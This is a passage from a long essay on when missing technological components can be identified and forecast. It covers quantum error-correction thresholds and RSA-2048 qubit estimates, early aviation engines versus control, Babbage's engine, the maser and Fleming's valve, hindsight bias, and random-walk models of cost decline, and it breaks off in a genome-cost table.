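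Several groups proved versions of the theorem, among them Knill, Laflamme and Zurek in *Resilient Quantum Computation* and Aharonov and Ben-Or in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*. Earlier methods needed increasingly accurate parts as the computation grew longer, but the theorem showed that a fixed accuracy was enough for a computation of any length. Like Kao's finding about scattering, this result showed that the required performance was not physically out of reach.

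A code's threshold is the error rate below which error correction starts to help. A useful machine requires a lower error rate, because a computer just below the threshold might need an impractically large number of qubits.

In the 1990s Preskill suggested a target for the whole machine of about a million qubits and an error rate of one in a million per operation. He added in *Quantum Computing* that this accuracy was not "etched in stone" and might be too conservative. It was too conservative. Zalka had already estimated in *Threshold Estimate for Fault Tolerant Quantum Computing* that codes could tolerate gate errors of about one in a thousand. In 2004 Knill's *Quantum Computing with Very Noisy Devices* gave evidence for a threshold above 3%, though reaching it required a huge number of extra qubits.

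The threshold rose most for chips on which each qubit can interact only with its neighbours. An earlier scheme for this layout had a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. In 2006, Raussendorf and Harrington's *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with high threshold in two dimensions* reached 0.75%, about 400 times higher, with no improvement in the qubits. Even for a single code, the threshold depends on the assumptions. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) gives a range of 0.5% to 1.14%, and the proven values are lower than the simulated ones. *Resource optimization for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2014) proves a threshold of 0.132% for one scheme and remarks that error rates much below 10⁻⁶ may never be achievable on a large scale. If the threshold had stayed at Preskill's first target, hardware might never have met it.

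### Below the threshold, but not yet useful

Google's quantum group crossed the code threshold in 2024. It used the surface code, which lays qubits out on a flat grid and has neighbouring qubits check one another. The code's size is its distance, d, and a logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical ones. Its error rate should follow

ε ∝ (p/p_thr)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_thr is the code's threshold. Below the threshold, each increase of two in d divides the errors by a constant factor. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a factor of 2.14. The largest logical qubit had distance 7, used 101 physical qubits including four extras, and went wrong in 0.143% of correction cycles. It held its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

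How far below the threshold the hardware can go matters more than crossing it, because this determines how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If the factor stayed at 2.14, the formula implies that reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take a distance of 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. If better hardware raised the factor to 10, a distance of 17 would be enough, with fewer than 600 physical qubits.

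The experiment also revealed a problem that nobody had put on the list. On earlier chips, high-energy impacts had caused bursts of errors about every ten seconds, which Google says it largely eliminated by changing the circuits. In long tests on the newer chips, a different kind of burst appeared about once an hour. These bursts kept error rates from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰ no matter how large the code was, and the group didn't know what caused them.

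Meanwhile, the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 (RSA with 2,048-bit keys) fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) cut the qubit count in his 2019 estimate with Martin Ekerå by a factor of 20. He assumed no better hardware, only more efficient arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that some operations consume.

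The 2026 estimates use different codes and sometimes different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) relies on codes that pack logical qubits more densely than the surface code. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar codes on atoms that lasers can move, which lets distant qubits interact. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for superconducting circuits in which one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare.

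| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Denser codes, 0.1% physical errors |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1 ms per correction cycle |
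| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |

The lowest estimate, from Pappalardo and colleagues, depends on the most demanding assumption, that cat qubits can go about a hundred years without a bit flip. That is far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only an hour, their estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. Cain and colleagues also describe machines of 11,000 to 14,000 atoms that could factor RSA-2048, but these would take much longer than 97 days.

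Preskill's million qubits thus looked far too few in 2010, about right in 2025 and too many in 2026, although he was considering the factoring of numbers smaller than RSA-2048. Part of the work is now automated. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to design circuits with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive three-qubit operations that dominate the calculation, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design.

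Hardware is also improving, but it is harder to say by how much. In March 2026 Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced atom-based systems had done error-corrected processing on up to 500 qubits, and that a trap had held 6,100 atoms but not yet computed with them. The journalist Owen Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that in November the company Quantinuum reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios processor. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a run on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years.

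Counts of logical qubits are a poor guide to progress because "logical qubit" can mean very different things. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company Infleqtion got 30 logical qubits from only 80 atoms by using a code that detects errors but can't correct them. A joint experiment by Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits for 12 logical ones and ran 2,132 two-qubit gates. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation. For comparison, the cat-qubit design for breaking RSA-2048 calls for 1,433 logical qubits and about 760 million Toffoli gates per run, and needs nearly ten runs on average.

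### Conditions for naming a threshold

Kao could set a threshold for the missing fibre because the telephone network already existed and its engineers knew how far apart the repeaters could be. A quantum computer that could break RSA exists only as a design, so its requirements change whenever someone finds a better circuit or error-correcting code. This is why the estimated number of qubits needed could fall twentyfold between 2019 and 2025 on the same assumed hardware.

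It also helped that people could study the component separately from the system. Tests on a 20-centimetre piece of silica in Harlow provided good evidence about a cable that nobody had built. The evidence was incomplete because half of Corning's losses arose at the boundary between core and cladding, which a solid block doesn't have. Similarly, Google found the hourly error bursts in quantum computing only when it ran many qubits together for hours. Testing a component alone can show that it fails, but can't guarantee that it will work in the finished system.

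A threshold also needs a quantity that people can measure and compare. Decibels per kilometre mean the same thing in any laboratory, although Kao had to build better instruments before he could measure them at the level that mattered. Error rates per operation are also fairly comparable, at least for similar hardware. Counts of logical qubits are comparable only if they come with the error rate and the number of operations the qubits can perform.

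Kao and Kompfner both knew roughly how much light glass lost, but only Kao had an estimate of the minimum loss that was physically possible. Like Kompfner, Szilard did not know the physical limit. He could say how many neutrons the element he needed had to release, but he had no reason to be sure that any element released that many. The threshold theorem provided similar knowledge of a limit for quantum computing by showing that the permitted error rate was above zero, though physicists still had to find out how far above.

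These conditions let people say what a component has to achieve, but not whether or when anyone will make it. Fluoride glasses transmit longer infrared wavelengths than silica does, and scattering is much weaker at those wavelengths. From the 1970s, researchers expected fluoride fibres to reach losses between 0.01 and 0.001 dB/km. They knew what the fibres would be used for, could test them separately, measured them in the same units as silica and had a calculated limit. But fluoride glass tends to form small crystals as it cools. Kanamori gives the best result as 0.45 dB/km over 60 metres, which is worse than ordinary silica fibre. Fusion researchers have also long had numerical targets without being able to predict when they would meet them.

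Fibre and quantum error correction are both cases where people named a threshold, so they can show what made naming one possible but not that the same conditions are always necessary. Of these conditions, a known physical limit is probably the easiest to do without. A company can sensibly ask for a battery at half the present price without knowing the lowest price physics allows, though it will have less reason to expect to get one.

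### The Gap Map

The Fundamental Development Gap Map is a current attempt to list missing components across many fields. Convergent Research, an organisation that sets up time-limited teams to build shared tools for science, released version 1.0 on 15 April 2025. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* describes asking scientists questions such as what tool would unblock their entire field. This is a sensible way to find reverse salients, since the people working in a field are likely to notice what is holding it back.

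Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* links three kinds of entry. An "R&D gap" is a problem holding back some part of science. A "foundational capability" is a tool, technology or dataset that could fill it. "Resources" are initiatives and organisations connected with each capability. An entry therefore gives a function and often some indication of how to achieve it. The map has no separate category for performance levels or arrival dates, although the text of an entry could include either.

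The map deliberately concentrates on gaps that a coordinated programme might close by building mid-sized infrastructure, and Convergent Research is looking for funders for such projects. The map is less likely to include missing components that need a new scientific concept or that a single laboratory could make.

Because the map is public and dated, people will later be able to check which of the listed capabilities arrived and whether they helped. It will be harder to check whether anyone knew how good those capabilities had to be. In the map's format, the fibre problem of 1966 might have appeared as the lack of a medium for carrying light over long distances, with clear glass fibre as the capability and STL and the British Post Office as resources. That entry would have been correct, but it could have been complete without the 20 dB/km target that Corning worked towards.

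## Components misjudged at the time or recognized only in hindsight

Asking scientists what is holding their field back works only if they can usually tell. By the 1890s, engines were light enough for flight, or nearly so, and the harder problem was keeping the machine balanced in the air. Yet several of the most capable inventors in the early history of flight thought they needed a lighter engine.

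### A lighter engine

Thomas Edison took up flight in the 1880s. He first turned rotors on a vertical shaft with an electric motor and measured their lift with a platform scale. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* (1990), he concluded that an engine would have to weigh no more than three or four pounds per horsepower. He then built an engine that burned ticker tape treated with nitrates, which turned the paper into guncotton, an explosive. During a trial a whole roll exploded, burning an assistant and singeing Edison's hair, and he soon gave up the work.

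Edison had named a function and a numerical threshold, as Kao later did for glass fibre. But his threshold was for a helicopter, whose rotor has to hold up the machine's entire weight. The propeller of a winged machine only has to overcome drag, which may be an eighth of the weight or less. In level flight the engine must supply a power of

P = Wv / (η × L/D)

where W is the weight, v the speed, L/D the ratio of lift to drag, and η the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful work. So the engine's threshold falls whenever somebody improves the wings or the propeller.

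Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, reached Edison's conclusion at far greater expense. He recalled in *Artificial and Natural Flight* that however he approached the problem, "the engine was always too heavy." He built a steam-powered machine weighing three and a half tons and ran it along a half-mile track in Kent, with guardrails to hold it down. In 1894 it lifted off the track and broke through a guardrail. Maxim shut off the steam and abandoned the project, having decided that a practical machine would not be possible until the internal-combustion engine improved.

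Wilbur Wright drew the opposite lesson from Maxim's machine. In a September 1901 lecture, included in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, he argued that the machine had proved powerful enough to lift itself but had failed because its operators could not balance or steer it. The trial supports Wilbur's view more than Maxim's, since the machine did rise. It is still weak evidence about flight, because a machine running between rails doesn't have to balance.

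### Langley's words and Langley's work

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, concluded in 1891 that, as far as power went, flight was possible "with engines we now possess" (quoted in *Testing the Hypothesis*). He also said that taking off, staying level and landing safely would depend on an unexplored art, which he called "Aerodromics", although he is often remembered as thinking that flight needed only a good engine. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) repeats his calculation that one horsepower could carry a little over 200 pounds at about 40 miles an hour, but this was for bare flat plates. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft carried about 62 pounds per horsepower, since it had to push struts, wires and a pilot through the air.

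Langley nevertheless put most of his effort into the engine. In 1896 two of his unpiloted steam-driven models flew half a mile or more. In 1898, as war with Spain approached, the US government offered him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man, and he began enlarging the models. *Langley Aerodrome A* describes the power plant as his primary focus and says the models' structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft.

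The engine began as an eight-horsepower motor by Stephen Balzer that never ran for more than a few minutes. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, rebuilt it with water cooling, and McCutcheon (2022), in *Selected Early Engines*, gives its output as 52.4 horsepower. It weighed about 207 pounds with its water, according to AviationPros' *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History*. Google Arts & Culture puts the ratio at 2.4 pounds per horsepower, presumably for the engine alone, and reports that no engine in the world beat it until 1906. By either measure, Manly had roughly met Edison's threshold. But the aircraft, with Manly aboard, dropped off the end of its launching track into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December.

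These crashes don't prove that Langley had chosen the wrong component. He blamed the first on a part that caught on the launching platform, and Manly always regarded both as launching accidents. A French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in 1907 in a machine with essentially the same layout, which lends Manly's view some support. Monash University, however, faults Langley for spending too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses in a larger machine. More power did not make the Aerodrome a usable aircraft. In 1914 pilots fitted it with an 80-horsepower engine and got it into the air, but none could turn it by more than a few degrees.

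### Balance before power

Wilbur's lecture divided the difficulties of flight into those of wings, of power, and of balancing and steering. He said people had partly solved the first two and would be able to fly once they could balance and steer, because "all other difficulties are of minor importance." The lecture documents that he had identified a missing function about a year before the Wrights largely supplied it with their 1902 glider.

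Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who collected reports of flying experiments, had concluded by 1894 that balance was the most important and difficult problem remaining. He noted that the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and that experimenters had since built some weighing about 8 to 11. The case for waiting for a better engine had been much stronger a few years earlier. Alphonse Pénaud, who built a toy helicopter, also tried to build a machine that could carry a man, but was frustrated by the lack of a light engine. He was probably right that he needed one in the 1870s.

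The Wrights thought progress had been slow because nobody had practiced enough. They estimated that Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot who died in a crash in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights saw that this would not work for larger machines, because gusts push harder on bigger wings while the pilot weighs the same. They twisted the wings instead, so that the air supplied a correcting force that grew with the disturbance. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides.

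The Wrights looked for an engine only after that. They asked several manufacturers for one that produced eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy. One offered a 135-pound motor rated at eight horsepower, but it had a single small cylinder and the Wrights didn't trust the rating. They built their own with the machinist Charles Taylor and had it running on the test block six weeks after they started the design. It produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds, then settled at 12 as it warmed up. Orville later wrote that an engine of its size should have produced more than twice as much.

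| Engine | Weight | Power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's requirement, 1880s | – | – | 3–4 |
| The Wrights' request, late 1902 | 200 lb | 8 hp | 25 |
| Motor offered to the Wrights | 135 lb | 8 hp (rated) | 17 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 180 lb | 12 hp | 15 |
| Manly's engine, with water | 207 lb | 52.4 hp | 4 |

Going by the weight given in *1903 Engine*, the engine the Wrights flew on 17 December 1903 was almost four times as heavy for its power as Manly's, which had gone into the Potomac nine days earlier. Hobbs writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that Manly wanted a performance many people thought impossible, while the Wrights wanted one considerably better than average and regarded the engine as secondary.

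Wilbur's diagnosis was better than Langley's programme, but it was incomplete. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. They came to suspect the published tables of air pressure, so they built their own testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes. Wilbur's lecture had listed propellers among the things people already knew how to build, and the brothers expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but they found none. After months of argument, they designed propellers that turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. At that lower efficiency, the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower for the same thrust, and their engine could sustain only 12.

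He was much less accurate about the date. After the disappointing trials of summer 1901, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he predicted that men would fly someday, but not in the brothers' lifetime. They flew about 28 months later, though they had not fully solved the problem of balance. Their machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not completely fix this until September 1905.

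### Babbage and Victorian machining

Charles Babbage never completed a full-sized calculating engine, and later writers misjudged why. A common explanation was that Victorian workshops could not cut metal precisely enough, which would make precision machining the missing component. In 1991 the Science Museum in London tested this explanation by finishing the calculating section of his Difference Engine No. 2, which he had designed between 1847 and 1849.

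A difference engine produces mathematical tables using only addition. Babbage used the expression x² + x + 41 in demonstrations. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The differences between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the differences between those are always 2. To get the next value, the machine adds 2 to 8, making 10, and then adds 10 to 61, making 71. Difference Engine No. 2 does the same with 31-digit numbers and seven levels of differences, and its calculating section has about 4,000 parts.

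The museum's team, led by the curator Doron Swade, used modern machine tools but worked to tolerances that Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had achieved, which it established by measuring his surviving parts. It also chose metals close to those of the period. The machine worked, and the few mistakes in the drawings were ones Babbage could have corrected. His design also requires less precision than it appears to. At each step, wedges push the number wheels back to exact positions so that small errors don't build up, and the machine jams if a wheel has strayed too far.

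The 1991 engine shows that Victorian precision was good enough, but not that it was cheap enough. Modern tools make hundreds of nearly identical parts with little effort, while Clement's workshop needed a great deal of skilled labour to make them. Before giving up in 1842, the government had spent about £17,500 on Babbage's first difference engine, at a time when a steam locomotive cost less than £1,000.

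Better evidence comes from Sweden, where Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard built a working difference engine in 1843 and an improved one by 1853. Theirs was much smaller than Babbage's, with 15 digits and four levels of differences, but they made it with the machining of the time. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought the improved engine, but there were few other buyers because clerks could still calculate tables by hand. Babbage probably failed because he lacked some combination of money, good relations with his engineer, and a customer for whom the machine was worth its price. This doesn't show whether he could have built his Analytical Engine, a much larger machine that would have followed programmed instructions.

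### Old ideas and new equipment in the maser

Historians sometimes describe an invention as late because all its ingredients had been known for decades, and they often cite the maser as an example. The maser amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, in which radiation of the right frequency can make a molecule that already has extra energy release it as more of the same radiation. Einstein described this process in 1916 and 1917. Radio engineers had been making oscillators since the 1910s by feeding an amplifier's output back into its input. Charles Townes of Columbia University combined the two ideas in 1951.

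But molecules with less energy absorb the same radiation. In a gas at temperature T, the ratio of molecules in the upper state to molecules in the lower state is e^(−hν/kT), where ν is the frequency and h and k are physical constants. For ammonia at room temperature and 24 billion cycles per second, this ratio is 0.996. Slightly more molecules can always absorb than emit, so the gas weakens the signal.

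Townes's solution was to send a beam of ammonia through an electric field that separated the high-energy molecules from the rest. The high-energy molecules entered a metal cavity, where microwaves bounced around and stimulated them to emit more. The device would oscillate if the molecules supplied energy faster than the cavity lost it. Townes worked this out on a park bench in Washington in the spring of 1951 and recorded it in his notebook that May. He got the device working with James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger in 1954.

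The earliest practical date for a maser is closer to 1945 than to 1917. Physicists first measured how ammonia absorbs microwaves in 1934, when generating such short waves was very hard. Good sources and detectors for them came out of wartime radar research. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard soon produced a crystal in which more atomic nuclei were in the upper state than in the lower one, and Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow arrived at the maser independently. If only a clever combination of old ideas had been missing, it would be odd for several groups to come so close to a maser within a few years of getting the equipment.

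Still, missing ideas do seem to have caused the last few years of delay. Physicists mostly studied matter close to equilibrium, where absorption always exceeds stimulated emission, and the engineers who understood feedback seldom thought about molecules. Townes recalled senior colleagues telling him to stop because the device could not work, but his recollection, like Szilard's story of the street crossing, dates from after the event.

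Before the maser was invented, people wanted a device that could generate waves only millimetres long, which existing tubes could not produce well. Townes served on a committee on this problem. The first maser, which used ammonia, instead produced waves of about 1.25 centimetres, which existing tubes could already make at far higher power. It turned out to be valuable because its frequency was so steady.

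### A radio valve before radio

The device that showed the Edison effect existed before the technology that needed it. In 1883 Edison applied for a patent on a light bulb with a metal plate inside. A current crossed the vacuum from the hot filament to the plate only when he connected the plate to the positive side of the supply. He proposed using the device to monitor voltage.

John Ambrose Fleming, who advised Edison's company in London, studied the effect over the following years. By 1904 he was working for Guglielmo Marconi's wireless company, which needed a better detector. A radio signal produces a current that reverses direction hundreds of thousands of times a second or more. An ordinary meter's needle can't move that fast, so it shows only the average, which is zero. Fleming realised that a bulb with a plate would block the current in one direction, leaving a pulsing current whose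 average is about 32% of its peak, enough to move a needle. He patented the valve in November 1904, twenty-one years after Edison's application.

For much of that time, though, nobody had any use for it. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the late 1880s, and Marconi began sending messages with them in the mid-1890s. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* proposes that an invention can happen only if it is technically possible and has a market, so a delay needs explaining only once both conditions hold. By that standard, Fleming's valve was less than ten years late. Marconi also had other detectors that worked reasonably well.

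A wireless engineer in 1900 could correctly have said that the system lacked a sensitive and reliable detector, but he would have had no reason to look for one in the history of the light bulb. The component already existed, and only the idea of using it as a detector was missing. Fleming, who had worked on both electric lighting and wireless, supplied that idea. His valve also looks more important in retrospect than it did in 1904. Lee de Forest added a third electrode in 1906, and several years later engineers learned to use the result as an amplifier. Amplification made the valve the basis of electronics, and Fleming's version could not amplify.

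### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of construction and technology, tried to find out how often inventions arrive late, which a few well-known cases can't show. He used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate when each of 190 inventions could first have been built, and obtained dates for 166. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most of them could not have come much earlier than they did. Among the exceptions, general anaesthesia, the stethoscope and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, came fairly late.

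The delays were shorter for inventions made after 1900. One possible reason is that more trained people were looking, with better laboratories and quicker communication. Another is that later inventions relied more on parts that were themselves new. The transistor dates from 1947, so a device that needs transistors and appeared in 1955 can't have been more than eight years late. The list also leaves out anything that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet, so it may be missing some of the longest delays of the modern period.

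Potter also found that inventors were more often waiting for a material, a tool or a machine than for a scientific discovery. Edgerton (2008) similarly points out in *The Shock of the Old* that people were flying before there was aeronautical engineering, and taking photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply mainly to components that need a new concept. If most components need better materials or tools instead, contemporaries had at least a chance of naming them.

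The estimates are dates at which someone could have made a working example, even if it was useless. By that standard, Babbage's engine was possible in his lifetime, though hardly anyone wanted to buy one. A very expensive machine and a cheap, reliable one get the same date, although a component often makes other inventions possible only once it is cheap and reliable enough.

The model also has information about how each invention turned out, so it can work backwards from the finished design to a list of parts and estimate when the last one became available. Nobody at the time had that design to work from. A short delay therefore suggests that people found the design soon after the parts existed, but it doesn't show that anyone knew beforehand which part was missing. Potter has published the full prompt and the model's output for each invention, so specialists can check each date.

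### Two answers about the airplane

More than a century after the Wrights' first flight, careful writers still name different components as the one that held the airplane back. According to Marginal Revolution, Potter dates the feasibility of powered flight to the late 1880s because engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which puts the Wrights "only just behind". Hobbs, who spent his career designing aircraft engines, writes that the Wrights correctly identified control as the basic problem.

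Most of this disagreement disappears once one specifies the question. If a technology needs several components, it arrives when the last of them does:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Engines became good enough for powered flight in the 1880s or 1890s, and the Wrights had adequate control by 1902, so control came last. But estimating the earliest possible date for the airplane means using the earliest date each component could have arrived. The Wrights made their 1902 glider from wood, cloth and wire, which were all available decades earlier. Control could therefore have come much sooner, and the engine would have been the last missing component.

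Both answers are defensible, but only one, balance, would have helped an inventor in 1900. Someone deciding what to work on needs to know which component will arrive last if things go on as they are. The light engine was already on its way because manufacturers of cars and boats wanted it too, whereas hardly anyone was practising balance.

The date when engines became light enough is also disputable, because how light they had to be depended on the wings and propellers. An engine of 15 pounds per horsepower was enough with the Wrights' wings and propellers, but it might not have been with the wings of 1880 and the propellers that Maxim used. Saying that engines were light enough by 1880 assumes that the rest of the aircraft was already as good as it later became.

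### What hindsight does to the evidence

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some readers nothing about the result and told others that a particular outcome had occurred. He asked the second group to judge how likely each outcome had been, using only the rest of the account. Readers who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told it had happened gave it 57%. Reporting a false outcome had a similar effect, raising the average probability given to a Gurkha victory from about 21% to 38%.

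People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. Townes and Szilard may likewise have sincerely remembered more foresight, or more opposition, than there was.

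In later experiments, warning people about the bias did little to reduce it, but asking them to explain how things might have turned out differently helped more. The same exercise can be applied to December 1903. Langley's launching gear might have worked on the 8th, and Manly might have flown a mile down the Potomac. The Wrights might have wrecked their machine on the 14th, when it did stall and break several parts. Histories would then probably credit Manly's superb engine and present the Wrights as bicycle makers who never took power seriously enough. A more modest case for control still holds. The first flight would have happened without better control, but Langley's aircraft would have been almost unable to turn, so a *useful* airplane would still have required it.

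### Histories that contain only successes

Choosing cases from successful inventions distorts the record further. Suppose experts name 100 missing components, and 20 of them arrive and prove essential. A historian who starts from the technologies that worked will find those 20 forecasts but may miss the other 80, which would make the experts' success rate look like 100% instead of 20%. Potter's list has the same problem because everything on it was eventually invented. It can show how long inventions took once they were possible, but not how many hoped-for components turned out to be impossible or unnecessary.

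Famous mistakes are a biased sample too. People retell Kompfner's rejection of glass fibre because fibre succeeded, but nobody writes about the managers who turned down a material that was hopeless. Choosing which anecdotes to include can therefore make experts look either wise or foolish.

A fairer test would start from old lists of what a field was missing and check every entry. Chanute's 1894 review is a good candidate because he wrote it before anyone had flown and divided the problem into ten parts. He was right that balance was the hardest part left and that engines were nearly good enough. He was too confident about the published formulas for air pressure, which the Wrights later replaced. He also thought an adequate machine must be able to rise under any conditions and expected that it would eventually do so on a rotating screw, but airplanes succeeded without this ability by using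 runways.

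## A measured gap and an improving trend as signs of arrival

In 1894, Chanute could tell that engines were nearly good enough for flight because experimenters had been weighing them. A forecaster who knows a component's present level, its threshold and its rate of improvement can also calculate when it will reach that threshold. This calculation was wrong for two components with famous thresholds. Cheap genome sequencing arrived about a decade earlier than calculated, and fusion by magnetic confinement is decades late.

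### From a gap to a date

The performance gap is the measured distance between a component's present level and its threshold. If the component improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, it makes sense to measure the gap on a logarithmic scale:

a = ln(present cost / threshold cost)

For a quantity that has to rise, the ratio is the other way up. A component that costs $1,000 and needs to cost $100 has a gap of ln 10, or about 2.3. In plain dollars it would be halfway there at $550, but if its cost falls by the same percentage each year, it reaches $550 after only about a quarter of the time. If the logarithm of the cost falls by m a year, then

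time left = a / m

With m = 0.2, which means the cost falls by 18% a year, the component arrives in 11.5 years.

Estimating when a component will arrive requires both the size of the gap and the rate of improvement. In 1966 Kao knew the gap for glass fibre but had no trend from which to estimate when it would close. The threshold can also move closer, as it did when the number of qubits needed to break RSA fell. If the gap is a, the component improves at a rate m, and the threshold moves closer at a rate r, the time left is a/(m + r).

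Dedehayir and Mäkinen measured related gaps in personal computers from 1996 to 2006. They compared processor speeds (161 data points) with the minimum speeds that games required (1,207 data points), and did the same for graphics memory. Game requirements lagged behind the hardware throughout. The gap in processor speed reached as much as 2,300 megahertz but began to narrow after 2003, while the gap in graphics memory kept widening.

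Dedehayir and Mäkinen measured these gaps in megahertz and megabytes, which can make a constant lag look like a growing one. Suppose games always require a quarter of the memory on the best graphics chip. When the best chip goes from 32 to 512 megabytes, the gap grows from 24 to 384 megabytes, but on a logarithmic scale it stays at ln 4. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that graphics memory usually doubles at each step, so the computed gaps tend to grow.

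Dedehayir and Mäkinen also measure the gap to the leading component, not to a threshold. They suggest that game developers held back demanding games until enough customers owned computers that could run them. If so, developers kept the gap open on purpose, and its size is little evidence of how long they would have needed to close it.

### Progress as a random walk

Real progress is uneven, so a single date is misleading without some idea of the likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

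yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling) and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a shock that raises the cost, the forecast starts from the higher cost, whereas an ordinary trend-line model predicts that the cost will return to the old line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only what was known then. They forecast each of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer, from its previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years to come in runs.

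Farmer and Lafond ask what a technology will cost at a given date. Someone waiting for a component wants to know when its cost will cross a given line, which is a standard problem in the mathematics of random walks. If the gap is a, the component approaches its threshold at an average rate m, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation (volatility) s, then

mean arrival time = a / m

variance of arrival time = a·s² / m³

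The walk takes about a/m years, and each year adds s² to the variance of the log cost, for a total of a·s²/m. Dividing by m² converts this to a variance in years, which gives the variance formula, a·s²/m³. For a tenfold gap with m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the mean is 11.5 years and the standard deviation is 3.4 years.

A fast trend doesn't make the date easier to predict. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, with a volatility of roughly 0.02 + 0.76m. With the formulas above, this means the arrival date of a component expected in ten years has a standard deviation of about two and a half to three years, whether the component has a small gap and improves by 10% a year or a much larger gap and improves by 40%.

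So far this assumes that the forecaster knows m. In practice it has to be estimated from past data, and the estimate depends only on the first and last points, however many lie between them. With ten years of data and s = 0.2, the standard error of m is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. If the true rate is one standard error above or below 0.2, the tenfold gap takes 9 or 17 years to close. At two standard errors, it takes 7 or 31. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the variance of a cost forecast τ years ahead, based on n years of data, grows in proportion to

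τ + τ²/n

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend. The second is larger whenever τ exceeds n, so uncertainty about the trend matters more than future shocks when a forecast reaches further ahead than the records go back.

The hindcasts may also overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

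People learn by making things, and Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts from this law usually err in the same direction as forecasts from time alone, and by similar amounts. This makes sense, because the two methods predict the same thing if production grows at a steady rate.

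### The $1,000 genome

By 2002 geneticists were already talking about a $1,000 genome, a price at which doctors might sequence a patient's DNA routinely. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what its large sequencing centres spent per genome, so the threshold, the gap and the trend were all known. The last column of the table is a forecast of when the cost would reach $1,000, based on the pace in each row.

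| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since previous row | Forecast date for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – | – |
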